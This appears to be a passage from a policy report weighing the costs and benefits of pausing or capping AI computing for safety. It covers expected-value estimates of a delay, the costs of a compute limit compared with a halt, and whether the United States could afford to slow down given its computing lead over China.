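Even a small reduction in risk can be worth a lot if the harm is large enough. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, as in the earlier example, and risk fell by 50% a year, a two-week delay would be worth about $0.13 billion, or ten times that for a catastrophe ten times as bad. In the table, however, safety progress depends only on time. A developer that also moved staff and computing power into safety research could reduce the risk faster, while one that spent the delay on other work might not reduce it at all.

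A limit that keeps chips in use should cost the developer less than a halt that leaves them idle. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a limit of about 20%, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

For a country, the main risk of a pause may be losing its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

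The modelled limits give a rough check on this argument. If both countries used the same share of their computing for research and only the United States made a 4.3-fold cut, it would still have about twice as much research computing as China. After a tenfold cut, it would have slightly less than China. The comparison assumes that American companies can use their computing as effectively as China can. Parrack considers the objection that the nine-to-one ratio would overstate the American advantage if China pooled its computing while American companies remained divided.
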